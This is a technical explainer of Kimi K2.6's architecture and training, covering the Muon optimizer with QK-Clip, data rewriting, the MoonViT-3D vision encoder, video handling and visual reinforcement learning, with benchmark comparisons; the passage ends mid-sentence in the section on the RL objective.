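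A larger window reduces the need for such methods. K3 accepts 1,048,576 tokens and uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers and a version of MLA in the other 24. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with its full window and no context management. Compacting the context whenever it reached 300K tokens raised the score only to 91.2.

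### Keeping earlier reasoning

Context space also affects what K2.6 retains between requests. The repository includes a chat template, a script that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model reads. While the model is still making tool calls for a request, the template keeps all the reasoning since the last finished answer. Once the model has answered and the user writes again, the template drops that reasoning and keeps only the visible answers and tool messages. This saves a lot of space, but the model no longer has the reasoning behind its earlier replies.

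The "preserve thinking" option keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns in the sequence. In the model card's example, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning (473, 921, 235, 215 and 222) and gives the first three. When the user then asks for the other two, the model should reply with 215 and 222. Without the option, those numbers would no longer be in the sequence, and the model could only make up new ones.

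The same thing happens in programming. An agent may consider three ways to fix a bug, reject two of them for good reasons and mention only the third in its answer. If the user later reports that the fix failed, an agent that can no longer see its earlier reasoning may try one of the rejected fixes.

Moonshot claims that preserving past reasoning improves performance in coding agents, but it leaves the option off by default and recommends it only in thinking mode. It turned the option on to test K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, whereas the K2.5 report gives a score obtained without thinking, which complicates the comparison between the two models. Preserving reasoning is no longer optional in K3. Moonshot trained the model with its past reasoning in context, and developers have to send that reasoning back with every new request.

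## Pre-training: optimizer, text data and hardware

Everything known about K2.6's pre-training is inferred from K2 and K2.5, and it applies only if Moonshot built K2.6 from K2.5's weights, which it probably did. Moonshot trained K2 from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then made K2.5 by continuing training from a checkpoint saved late in K2's training.

High-quality text is limited, so the Kimi Team wanted K2 to learn more from each token. *Kimi K2* describes two ways of doing this: using a more efficient optimizer and rewriting good text.

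### Muon and AdamW

For each parameter, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the prediction error. The optimizer then calculates how far to move the parameter. AdamW does this separately for each parameter, dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so parameters with small gradients still move at a useful speed.

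Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix is a sum of independent channels, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength called its singular value. In a typical gradient matrix, a few channels are far stronger than the rest. Muon keeps all the channels but gives them equal strength, so the model also learns from the weaker signals.

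A gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has two channels. One has strength 3 and responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the other has strength 1 and responds to their difference. AdamW's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and eliminates the difference channel. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it changes both channels equally.

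For a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, K2's update is:

M ← μM + G

W ← W − η(0.2 √max(n, m) · O + λW)

Here G is the gradient, M is a decaying sum of past gradients, μ sets how fast it decays, O is M with its strengths equalized, and η is the learning rate. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Moonshot paper, added the factor in front of O and the term λW. The entries of an equalized matrix get smaller as the matrix gets larger, so without the factor, large matrices would be updated too slowly. The term λW, called weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, some weights in an 800-million-parameter test model grew too large, and Muon lost its early lead.

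Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes a singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The final value is only roughly 1, but Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds gave a more accurate result without improving the model.

Muon uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running quantity per parameter instead of two. However, it needs the complete matrix, which large training systems usually split across GPUs, and its computation grows with the cube of the matrix's width, as *Dion3* (2026) points out. For K2, equalizing all the expert matrices takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per step, compared with about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for the model itself on a batch of 67 million tokens. This adds only about 0.4% to the computation, provided the GPUs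 don't duplicate the work.

### How much Muon saves

Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, which reached the same loss with about 52% of the computation AdamW needed. They also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and AdamW to train a matching model. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on the coding test HumanEval, while the AdamW model scored 29.3. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were nearly equal (60.4 and 60.2).

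Independent estimates of the saving vary. The paper *Muon* (2025), which tested mixture-of-experts models with latent attention, also found that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Mazarakis and colleagues, 2025) found a saving of only 10% to 15% in tokens. Batch size may explain part of the difference, because Muon works better than AdamW with very large batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, and its results improved as the batches grew while AdamW's didn't. K2's batches were very large, so Muon was a sensible choice. It is doubtful that Muon halved the computation, though, since the curves that Liu and colleagues fitted slowly get closer as computation increases.

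A lower pre-training loss also doesn't guarantee a better finished model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pre-training data, AdamW comes out ahead of Muon after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point at fewer tokens per parameter. In Moonshot's own test, however, Moonlight scored higher than its twin on all four benchmarks after each was fine-tuned with its original optimizer. Moonlight had seen about 535 tokens per active parameter by then, slightly more than K2 at the end of its run, but K2 is far larger, so the result may not carry over.

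### Why attention scores grew out of control

When Moonshot scaled Muon up, the attention scores that go into the softmax grew too large. In Moonlight, the largest score in some layers passed 100 early in training and later fell by itself. In a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps.

When attention scores are this large, softmax tends to put nearly all of a head's weight on a single token. Su (2025) explains in *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey* that at best this wastes the head, but it can also make the gradients spike or the whole run collapse. Su, who worked on both Moonlight and K2, saw the same growth in scores in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with an Adam-type optimizer, so Muon isn't the only cause.

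*Kimi K2* offers a hypothesis about why attention scores are more prone to grow too large with Muon. The strongest channels of the query and key matrices limit how large a score can get. AdamW's updates tend to have a few dominant channels, while Muon's updates push on all channels equally, so one of them is more likely to line up with a channel that is already strong and strengthen it. Because a score is the product of a query and a key, doubling the strength of both matrices quadruples the score.

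Muon-trained weights have more evenly distributed singular values than AdamW-trained ones, but this is only indirect evidence that chance alignments cause the growth.

Moonshot tried several existing remedies before developing its own:

- A soft cap squeezes the scores into a fixed range before the softmax, but the underlying products of queries and keys keep growing.
- QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size. It works well in ordinary attention, but K2's multi-head latent attention never reconstructs the full keys when generating text, so there is nothing to rescale.
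- Normalizing only the parts that remain available did limit the scores, but it made the later extension to long contexts work poorly.
- Lower learning rates or stronger weight decay for the query and key matrices had too little effect.

### QK-Clip

The solution, QK-Clip, acts directly on the weights. As the model processes a batch, the training software records the largest score S in each attention head. After Muon has updated the weights, the software checks whether S was above a threshold, which Moonshot set at 100 for K2. If so, it calculates

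γ = 100 / S

and shrinks that head's query and key weights so that its scores fall by the factor γ. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, weight decay, the size adjustment and QK-Clip "MuonClip".

Latent attention complicates this because all the heads in a layer share the position part of the key. Shrinking that part would weaken heads that have no problem, so the position query has to take the whole reduction:

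| Weights | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Content query, separate for each head | √γ |
| Content key, separate for each head | √γ |
| Position query, separate for each head | γ |
| Position key, shared by all heads | 1 (no change) |

Suppose a head's largest score is 400, with 300 from content and 100 from position. Then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5. Halving both the content query and the content key reduces the content part to 300 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 75. Multiplying the position query by 0.25 reduces the position part to 25. The total is now 100, ignoring the small change from Muon's own update. A neighbouring head whose largest score is 80 keeps its weights unchanged.

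An early version clipped every head in a layer whenever one head exceeded the threshold. Su found that only a few heads per layer had growing scores, and that repeated shrinking harmed the others. A thousand reductions of 1% would leave a head with about 0.004% of its original score, not counting any increase from Muon's updates.

In K2's run of roughly 220,000 steps, the largest scores in some heads first passed 100 after about 7,000 steps. Muon kept raising these scores, and QK-Clip brought them back down. By step 70,000, 12.7% of K2's 3,904 heads (about 500) had triggered the clip at least once. After that, the largest score in every head fell below 100 without clipping, and QK-Clip no longer triggered.

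The team also tested whether clipping harms the model by training two small models, each with 3 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion were active. One used plain Muon, and the other used clipping with a much stricter threshold of 30. Their loss curves were nearly identical, and the team found no statistically significant decline on other tests.

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in prediction error that can force a team to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The published loss curve is unsmoothed, though it omits the very beginning of training. This is good evidence that MuonClip works at a trillion parameters, but Moonshot has reported no run of that size without the clip, so we can't tell whether K2 needed it. The precaution was still well worth taking, because scores had risen above 1,000 in a much smaller model.

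### Rewriting scarce text

K2's training text came from four areas: web pages, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Training on a valuable text once may not be enough for a model to learn the facts in it, but repeating the text many times encourages the model to memorize the wording. Moonshot therefore used a language model to rewrite some of the material, so that K2's training data would include the same facts in different words.

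For general knowledge, Moonshot used prompts to vary the style and point of view of the rewritten text. The software split long documents into sections, rewrote each one with the surrounding context available, then rejoined them. A further check compared the meaning of each new passage with its source. For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote good documents in a style similar to study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

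The team tested the knowledge rewriting on an early K2 checkpoint, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training material | Passes through it | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Rewriting the text once provided about 70% of the total gain, which fits Moonshot's decision to rewrite each collection at most twice for the training data. The test is evidence that the method helps a model learn facts, but it can't show whether the gain came from varied wording or from knowledge that the rewriting model added. *Kimi K2* reports no comparable test for mathematics, and it says that keeping invented facts out of rewritten text is still a challenge.

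### More code in K2.5

For K2.5, Moonshot kept the same four areas but added new text, limited how often the model could see each source and gave more weight to code. *Kimi K2.5* lists the kinds of code data that the team expanded:

- whole repositories, where a change in one file may require changes in several others
- issues (bug reports and feature requests), code reviews and commit histories, which record what was wrong, what reviewers objected to and how the code changed
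- programming documents extracted from PDFs and web pages

This material resembles an agent's work more closely than isolated source files do. For example, a commit linked to a bug report shows both a problem and its fix. However, most of K2.5's pre-training used sequences of 4,096 tokens, which hold only a few hundred lines of code, so the model probably learned more about connections between distant files in the later long-context stage.

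Moonshot says the new data improves skills such as writing patches and unit tests, but it doesn't give the proportion of code or a comparison with K2's mixture. K2.5's coding scores don't isolate the effect of the new data, because its reinforcement learning also included coding.

### Hardware and parallelism

Moonshot trained K2 and K2.5 on clusters of NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each server in K2's cluster had eight GPUs and 2 TB of RAM, and eight 400-gigabit network connections linked it to the others. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the total number of GPUs.

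During training, K2's weights and accumulated gradients take up about 6 TB, far more than one GPU can hold. Moonshot spread them over groups of 256 GPUs by combining 16-way expert parallelism with 16-way pipeline parallelism. The pipeline divides the layers into 16 successive stages, which process different small portions of a batch at the same time. Larger clusters run several copies of this arrangement on different data and combine their gradients.

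The model states took about 30 GB per GPU. The rest of the memory held activations, the intermediate results reused to calculate gradients. They didn't all fit, so the software recalculated those that needed little computation, stored some in an 8-bit format and moved the remainder to the servers' ordinary memory. Moonshot didn't use the 8-bit format for the calculations because it had seen signs in early tests that this might reduce quality.

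### The Decoupled Encoder Process

Images upset this arrangement. Developers usually put the vision encoder in the first pipeline stage, along with the table that turns text tokens into numbers. But one batch may contain many large images and the next only a few small ones, so the first stage's workload varies widely and the later stages have to wait for it. K2.5's training system avoids this by taking the encoder out of the pipeline, in a method that Moonshot calls the Decoupled Encoder Process. Each training step has three phases:

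1. Every GPU has its own copy of the encoder, which is small, and the system divides the images and video evenly among all the GPUs. It keeps only the encoder's final outputs, discards the activations and sends the outputs to the first pipeline stage.
2. The language model trains on the combined text and visual inputs, using the same pipeline as for text alone. This also yields the gradients for the encoder's outputs.
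3. The GPUs run the encoder again to recover the discarded activations, then use those gradients to work out the changes to the encoder's own weights.

The method requires an extra run of the encoder, which takes little computation compared with the language model. *Kimi K2.5* reports 90% of the efficiency of text-only training. If that refers to tokens processed per second, which the report doesn't specify, training on the same number of tokens would take about 11% longer. Moonshot gives no figure for the conventional arrangement on the same model, so it isn't clear how much the new method improved efficiency.

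### Total computation

Moonshot hasn't said how much computation it used, but the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token can cover both runs. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into calculating the gradients. For K2's 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5's additional 15 trillion:

6 × 32.6 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million H800 GPU-hours to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. At that rate, the two Kimi runs would have taken nearly 5 million GPU-hours. The real number is probably higher, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

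The formula omits the computation for comparing tokens in attention, which adds up to 8% with sequences of 4,096 tokens. The token count also omits the final phases of K2's pre-training and K2.5's long-context stage. Including all of these brings the total to roughly 7 × 10²⁴.

Even this covers only the main pre-training runs. It excludes the encoder's separate training, small-scale experiments, failed runs, text rewriting, and all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also excludes an unknown amount of training that turned K2.5 into K2.6.

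## Images and video: what "natively multimodal" means

Moonshot AI calls K2.6 a "native multimodal" model in its model card. "Multimodal" means that the model accepts several kinds of input, in this case text, images and video. "Native" suggests that it learned to process images and video during pre-training, instead of having a vision component added to a finished text model. This is partly true of K2.6. A text model came first, but about half of the known pre-training behind K2.6 mixed text with images and video.

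The published code and weights document K2.6's vision design well. The training history again comes from K2.5 and probably applies to K2.6.

### From a screenshot to tokens

An image passes through the vision encoder MoonViT-3D, then a small network called the projector, and then the language model.

The software first adds black pixels along the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28, which gives 1932 × 1092. It then cuts the image into 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. The preprocessing code is in a Hugging Face copy of K2.6's repository, and the patch size is in Hugging Face's library documentation, *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026).

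Each patch has 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value). The encoder turns them into a list of 1,152 numbers and adds another list that represents the patch's place in the image. These position lists come from a learned table of 64 rows and 64 columns, which the software resizes to fit the image's grid of patches, as vLLM's source code for the encoder shows.

The lists then pass through the encoder's 27 transformer layers, which have 16 attention heads each. In these layers, every patch can draw on every other patch of the same image, so a patch that contains the left half of an icon can use information from the right half. In the language model, by contrast, a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

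After the last layer, the software joins the four lists of numbers from each 2 × 2 block of patches end to end into one list of 4,608. This step has no learned parameters and discards nothing. The projector, which has about 54 million parameters, then converts each list into 7,168 numbers to match the width of the language model. These dimensions come from *MoonViT K2.6*, a copy of K2.6's vision weights that a user extracted and posted on Hugging Face.

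Each token therefore covers 28 × 28 pixels, and the screenshot becomes:

(1932 / 28) × (1092 / 28) = 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens

The prompt contains placeholders for the image, and the software replaces them with the projector's output. The language model then handles these visual tokens like text tokens. Its routers select experts for them, and its attention layers store a compressed record of each one. The screenshot takes up about 1% of the context window and 189 MB of the key-value cache.

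If the screenshot shows a terminal with characters 8 pixels wide and 16 high, each visual token covers about six characters, roughly as much as a token of ordinary text. But an empty part of the screen uses as many tokens as a full one of the same size.

### Original resolution and its limits

MoonViT-3D keeps each image's shape and, within a limit, its resolution. Many other vision models resize every image to a fixed square, which distorts wide screenshots and blurs small text, or cut large images into fixed tiles, which can split an object between tiles. To process several images together, the software joins their patches into one long sequence, a technique called packing, and restricts each patch's attention to patches from the same image. A batch can then combine a wide screenshot with a small icon without padding them to the same size.

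The limit is 16,384 patches per image, or about 3.2 million pixels. A 4K screenshot (3840 × 2160) has more than 42,000 patches, so the resizing code in a Hugging Face copy of K2.5 shrinks it to about 2392 × 1345 pixels, 62% of its original width and height. After padding, the image takes 4,214 tokens. Small text may become hard to read at this size, so it is better to send a 4K screenshot to K2.6 in several pieces when the fine print matters.

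A limit is necessary because encoder attention compares every patch with every other. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) found that encoding whole images at their original resolution worked better than slicing them, but identified this growth in computation as the main drawback.

The same paper added a compression method to the original MoonViT. This reduced the average number of visual tokens from 1,332 to 655 and the wait for the first output token from 386 to 186 milliseconds. The average test score hardly changed (66.2 before and 66.3 after). MoonViT may therefore give the language model more tokens than many questions require, although the average could hide losses on tasks that depend on small details.

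### Video in groups of four frames

A video is a series of images, and at 2,691 tokens per frame, fewer than 100 frames of full-HD video would fill K2.6's window. MoonViT-3D reduces the number of tokens to a quarter:

1. The software picks frames at regular intervals and divides them into groups of four. Before each group, it inserts the time of the first frame as text.
2. The encoder places the patches of all four frames in one sequence and marks which frame each patch came from. Attention can then connect patches across time as well as within a frame.
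3. After the last encoder layer, the software takes the four lists for each patch position, one from each frame, and averages them.
4. The 2 × 2 grouping and the projector work as they do for a still image.

Four frames thus produce as many tokens as one. The encoder compares the frames before their lists are averaged, so a patch's list may already record that a ball was moving left, and this can survive the averaging. Averaging the original frames would instead blur the ball. Averaging the lists in any order gives the same result, so the language model receives information about the order of frames within a group only if the encoder has recorded it in the lists.

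Moonshot tested K2.5 on long videos by sampling 2,048 frames at a resolution of 448, according to *Kimi K2.5*. If the frames were square, each group of four took 256 tokens and the whole video took 131,072, half the context window. Without averaging the frames in each group, the video would have taken 524,288 tokens, twice the window.

However, 2,048 frames from a one-hour film are almost two seconds apart, so the first and last frames of a group are more than five seconds apart. The software averages the frames in a group even if they show different scenes. The design is better suited to short clips with closely spaced frames.

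K2.5 still did well on long videos. It scored 75.9 on LVBench and 79.8 on LongVideoBench, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.5 and 77.7. On MotionBench, which tests the understanding of fine movement, the two were practically level (70.4 and 70.3). Moonshot didn't publish a comparison with and without averaging, so it isn't clear how much the method contributed. K2.6's results table has no video tests.

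For much longer videos, K2.5 relied on tools. In one of Moonshot's examples, it analyzed 24 hours of gameplay from *Black Myth: Wukong*, stored in 32 files. The orchestrator assigned each file to a sub-agent, which extracted still frames and examined them. One sub-agent used 82 frames for the game's prologue.

When K2.6 came out, Moonshot AI described video chat as experimental and supported it only through its own API. The limitation was in the software available elsewhere, since the same weights process images and video. Support has since spread to vLLM, whose code accepts groups of video frames, and to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which added the model family on 3 July 2026 and includes a video processor. The encoder handles only images, so K2.6 can't process dialogue or other sound in a video.

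### How Moonshot trained the vision system

The K2.5 report describes four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Parts trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder training | 1 trillion | Encoder |
| Alignment with K2 | Not stated ("very short") | Projector |
| Joint pre-training | 15 trillion | Encoder and language model |
| Long-context training | 500 billion, then 200 billion | Encoder and language model |

Moonshot built the encoder from SigLIP-SO-400M, an existing image encoder, and connected it to Moonlight, the small language model from its Muon experiments. The training task was to predict the text that went with an image or video, including captions, words visible in the picture and the coordinates of objects. Moonshot used the prediction errors to adjust the encoder.

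Using Moonlight saved a lot of computation because it has only about 3 billion active parameters. But an encoder adapted to Moonlight doesn't produce lists that K2 can use. Moonshot therefore briefly trained the projector alone to connect the encoder to K2, so that joint pre-training would start more smoothly.

In joint pre-training, both the encoder and the language model learned from a mixture of text and visual data. The visual data included:

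- captioned images, with strict limits on machine-written captions, which may describe things that aren't there
- books, web pages and tutorials that combine pictures with text
- documents in many languages, including dense layouts and multi-page files
- science and mathematics problems with figures, from school to university level
- images with marked objects, points or outlines
- videos, some of them hours long
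- screenshots of desktop, mobile and web software with records of what the user did
- screenshots paired with the code that produces them, which matter for interface design

Moonshot says the ratio of visual to text tokens was "moderate" and stayed constant, but it doesn't give the number, so readers can't calculate how many of the 15 trillion tokens were visual.

### When to add images

Developers often add most of the visual data late in training and in high proportions. Before training K2.5, the Kimi Team compared this approach with two earlier starting points. All the models had the same total number of text tokens and the same total number of visual tokens:

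| | From the start | After 50% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual share once images begin | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Vision knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Vision reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Starting early gave the best result in every category except text reasoning, where the middle option scored 0.1 points higher. The largest gains over the late start were in vision reasoning (4.8 points) and reading text in images (4.2 points).

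This comparison changes timing and proportion together. Visual tokens make up 10% of the total in every case, spread as 10% of the whole run, 20% of the last half or 50% of the last fifth. The team therefore can't tell whether the harm comes from introducing images late or from using a high concentration of them. A run with 20% visual data in the first half and only text in the second would have helped separate the two, because it would have matched the middle option's concentration but started earlier.

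*Kimi K2.5* also reports no error bars or repeated runs, and doesn't state the size of the models or which tests make up each category. Differences of less than a point, such as those in code, could easily be due to chance. The results for vision reasoning and reading are more convincing because the gaps are larger and the scores fall steadily as images are added later in training.

The learning curves suggest a possible reason. In the runs that introduced images midway or late, scores on text tasks dropped when the images first appeared, then gradually recovered. The team attributes the drop to the sudden change in the data, which disrupted what the model had learned about language. A model that sees its first image after 80% of the run has little time left to recover. If this is the main reason, a longer run would reduce the disadvantage of starting late.

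### How well the label fits

K2.5's joint training continued from a nearly finished checkpoint of K2, which had been trained only on text, so images were introduced about halfway through the combined training. The early schedule performed best, but K2.5's timing is closest to the middle one, which scored 3.1 points lower in vision reasoning.

The Kimi Team writes that K2.5 mixes text and vision at a constant ratio "throughout the entire training process". This is true of the joint stage, but not of all the training the weights have had.

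Continuing from K2 was still a reasonable choice, because starting again with images would have meant repeating trillions of tokens of text training. The joint stage also gave the model plenty of time to recover from any temporary drop in text performance. Whether K2.5 had such a drop is unknown, because Moonshot published learning curves only for the comparison models.

If "native" means that the model was trained on images from the beginning, the label is wrong for K2.5 and almost certainly for K2.6. vLLM's deployment guide for Moonshot AI's K2.6 says that this model, like K2.5, came from continued training on about 15 trillion mixed tokens "atop Kimi-K2-Base". But the wording is so close to Moonshot's description of K2.5 that it may be a copy, so it adds little evidence about how K2.6 was trained.

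The label fits much better if it refers to the depth of the training. A developer can add vision with little compute by leaving a finished language model unchanged and training only a projector that feeds it images. Moonshot instead trained the language model and the encoder together on about as many tokens as K2's entire text training run. This joint training is the best argument for calling the models natively multimodal.

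Images also enter the same sequence and pass through the same layers as text, without a separate program first turning them into a written description. But a model can work this way even if its projector was added with little extra training, so this alone isn't a good reason to call a model "natively multimodal".

K2.6 does not produce images itself, though some people use "natively multimodal" for models that do. When it builds a website with pictures or video clips, it calls separate generation tools, according to Moonshot AI's announcement.

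### Fine-tuning on text alone

After pre-training, a model may be able to describe a picture but not investigate it with tools. Developers usually teach this with examples of visual reasoning, in which a person or another model crops, rotates or enlarges an image and explains each step. Such examples are expensive to produce and tend to cover only simple diagrams and a few operations.

For K2.5, Moonshot used text-only examples for supervised fine-tuning, an approach it calls "zero-vision SFT". The examples taught the model to reason, write Python code and use the results. Since Python can open and analyze image files, the model could apply the same skills to pictures. For instance, it can count dark objects on a light background by writing code that converts the image to black and white and counts the separate black areas.

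In one example in *Kimi K2.5*, the finished K2.5 model was asked about a pie chart and wrote code to count the pixels of each colour. It found 13,752 blue and 18,032 green pixels among 58,778 coloured ones, and answered that the two areas together made up 54.1%.

In another example, K2.5 had to find a route through a maze from a bell to an ant. It estimated their positions by looking at the picture. Its code separated the walls from the passages and ran a standard search algorithm, which returned a path of 3,288 points. Because the search depended on those estimates, the example shows that code can make up for weak vision only when the model sees enough to write the right program.

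K2.5 was less reliable in a spot-the-difference puzzle. Its code marked 27 regions, and its output included a plan to narrow these down to eight differences, but its final answer listed ten.

Moonshot thinks text-only fine-tuning works because joint pre-training has already connected visual and written information, so skills learned with text can carry over to images. This is plausible, but Moonshot didn't repeat the experiment on a model without joint pre-training.

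In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples to the fine-tuning data gave "much worse" results on visual agent tasks. Moonshot gives no scores and suggests its visual examples may not have been good enough. So the result supports using good text examples over poor visual ones, but it doesn't show that visual fine-tuning is generally harmful.

### Reinforcement learning with images

After text-only fine-tuning, K2.5 sometimes failed to use the images it was given. Moonshot addressed this with reinforcement learning on problems that require looking at the image. These problems involved locating and counting objects, understanding charts and documents, and answering science or mathematics questions that depend on a figure.

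The reward varied with the task:

- For locating an object, it depended on how well the model's box overlapped the correct one. The measure is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are 20 pixels apart horizontally, this is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67.
- For outlining an object, the software compared the areas inside the two outlines in the same way.
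- For reading text, the reward depended on how many characters would have to change to make the answer correct.
- For counting, it depended on the difference from the correct number.

These rewards give partial credit, so the model can learn from an answer that is close. Moonshot also created visual puzzles and had K2 check the answers.

Accuracy rose on all four visual tests the team tracked during this training: MMMU-Pro, MathVision, CharXiv and OCRBench. Moonshot then used the model's successful attempts as new fine-tuning examples. These supplied the visual demonstrations that had been missing at the start, without people having to write them.

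Scores on text-only tests went up as well:

| Test | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

The team attributes the gains to practice with charts and counting, which it says made the model more certain when extracting structured information from text. But the report has no control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on text alone, so any further reinforcement learning might have improved the model's reasoning. Text training might even have raised these scores more.

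GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four questions and could be chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, so its gain of 1.7 points is unlikely to be chance. These results are good evidence that visual training didn't damage K2.5's text skills, but much weaker evidence that learning from images improved them.

Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to train on text and images together. It organized this training by ability, such as coding or reasoning, instead of keeping visual tasks separate.

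### How well K2.6 sees

Moonshot tested K2.6 on images both with and without Python. The Python runs allowed up to 50 steps, in which the model could write code, examine the result and try again. All scores are averages of three runs:

| Test | K2.5 | K2.5 with Python | K2.6 | K2.6 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
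| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| BabyVision (basic visual skills) | 36.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| V* (small details in large images) | – | 86.9 | – | 96.9 |

Without Python, K2.6 improved on K2.5 by only 0.9 to 3.3 points. With Python, it gained 28 points on BabyVision, 10 on V* and about 8 each on CharXiv and MathVision. K2.6's visual perception seems only slightly better than K2.5's, but it is much better at using code to analyze images. This fits its large gains in other kinds of tool use.

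The difference is clearest on BabyVision, whose tasks depend on basic visual skills and require little specialist knowledge. K2.6 solved only 39.8% of them by looking, compared with 87.4% of the mathematics problems with figures. In mathematics, it can often rely on the written question and its knowledge of the subject, which help little on BabyVision.

Python raised K2.6's BabyVision score to 68.5, so the image file often contained the information the model had missed without it. The encoder may have lost that information, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder provided, and the scores don't show which. The Python runs also gave the model more chances to reason and check its work, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

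Part of the benefit may come from looking more closely. The preprocessing software shrinks images that exceed the patch limit, so cropping a very large image restores detail. But it never enlarges images, so cropping a smaller one doesn't give the model more tokens for the same area unless the code also enlarges the crop.

Competing models have the same weakness to different degrees. On BabyVision without Python, Moonshot AI reports 51.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49.7 for GPT-5.4 and 14.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. With Python, GPT-5.4 rose to 80.2 and Claude to 38.4. Gemini rose to 68.3, about the same as K2.6, which had scored almost 12 points lower than Gemini without Python.

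An independent study also found that K2.6 struggles when it has to act on images alone. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 50 mazes, which the models had to solve one action at a time. K2.6 and Qwen each solved one maze, and Claude solved four. These low scores reflect more than vision, because the models also had to discover what the switches in most of the mazes did.

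A preliminary experiment on 15 other mazes is more informative about vision. The models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they received a text description of the current state along with the image, but in only five with the image alone. These totals combine all three models, but Guruprasad and colleagues found that the test conditions ranked consistently across them, so K2.6 probably had the same difficulty. An agent that uses K2.6 to operate software should therefore give it a text description of the screen whenever one is available.

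## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Moonshot has not published how it trained K2.6 after pre-training, so this section describes K2.5's training, based on *Kimi K2.5*, with details from *Kimi K2* where the newer report builds on the older one. Moonshot may have reused these methods for K2.6, but it has not confirmed this.

### Fine-tuning data

K2, K2 Thinking and unreleased in-house expert models wrote most of the example responses for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot selected these from candidates using human annotation and several stages of checking. The examples were meant to teach K2.5 to reason between actions and to call tools precisely. Moonshot calls the dataset large but doesn't give its size.

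The process follows the one Moonshot built for K2, which produced tens of thousands of tool-use examples as follows:

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools. Each agent received tasks, and each task had a rubric, a written list of what counts as success.
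3. Language models played the users. A simulator played the tools, kept track of the effects of earlier calls and sometimes returned a failure.
4. A judge model compared each finished attempt with the rubric and kept only the successful ones.

A simulator's output can differ from the real tool's, so for programming tasks Moonshot also ran the code in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and used real software tests. The judge model can reject only the faults that its rubric covers, so other faults of the older models can pass into the new one.

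### The objective

In K2.5's reinforcement learning, the model writes K answers to each problem, and answer j receives the reward rⱼ. For token i of answer j, let ρⱼᵢ be the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the older weights that wrote the answer. Training adjusts the weights to increase

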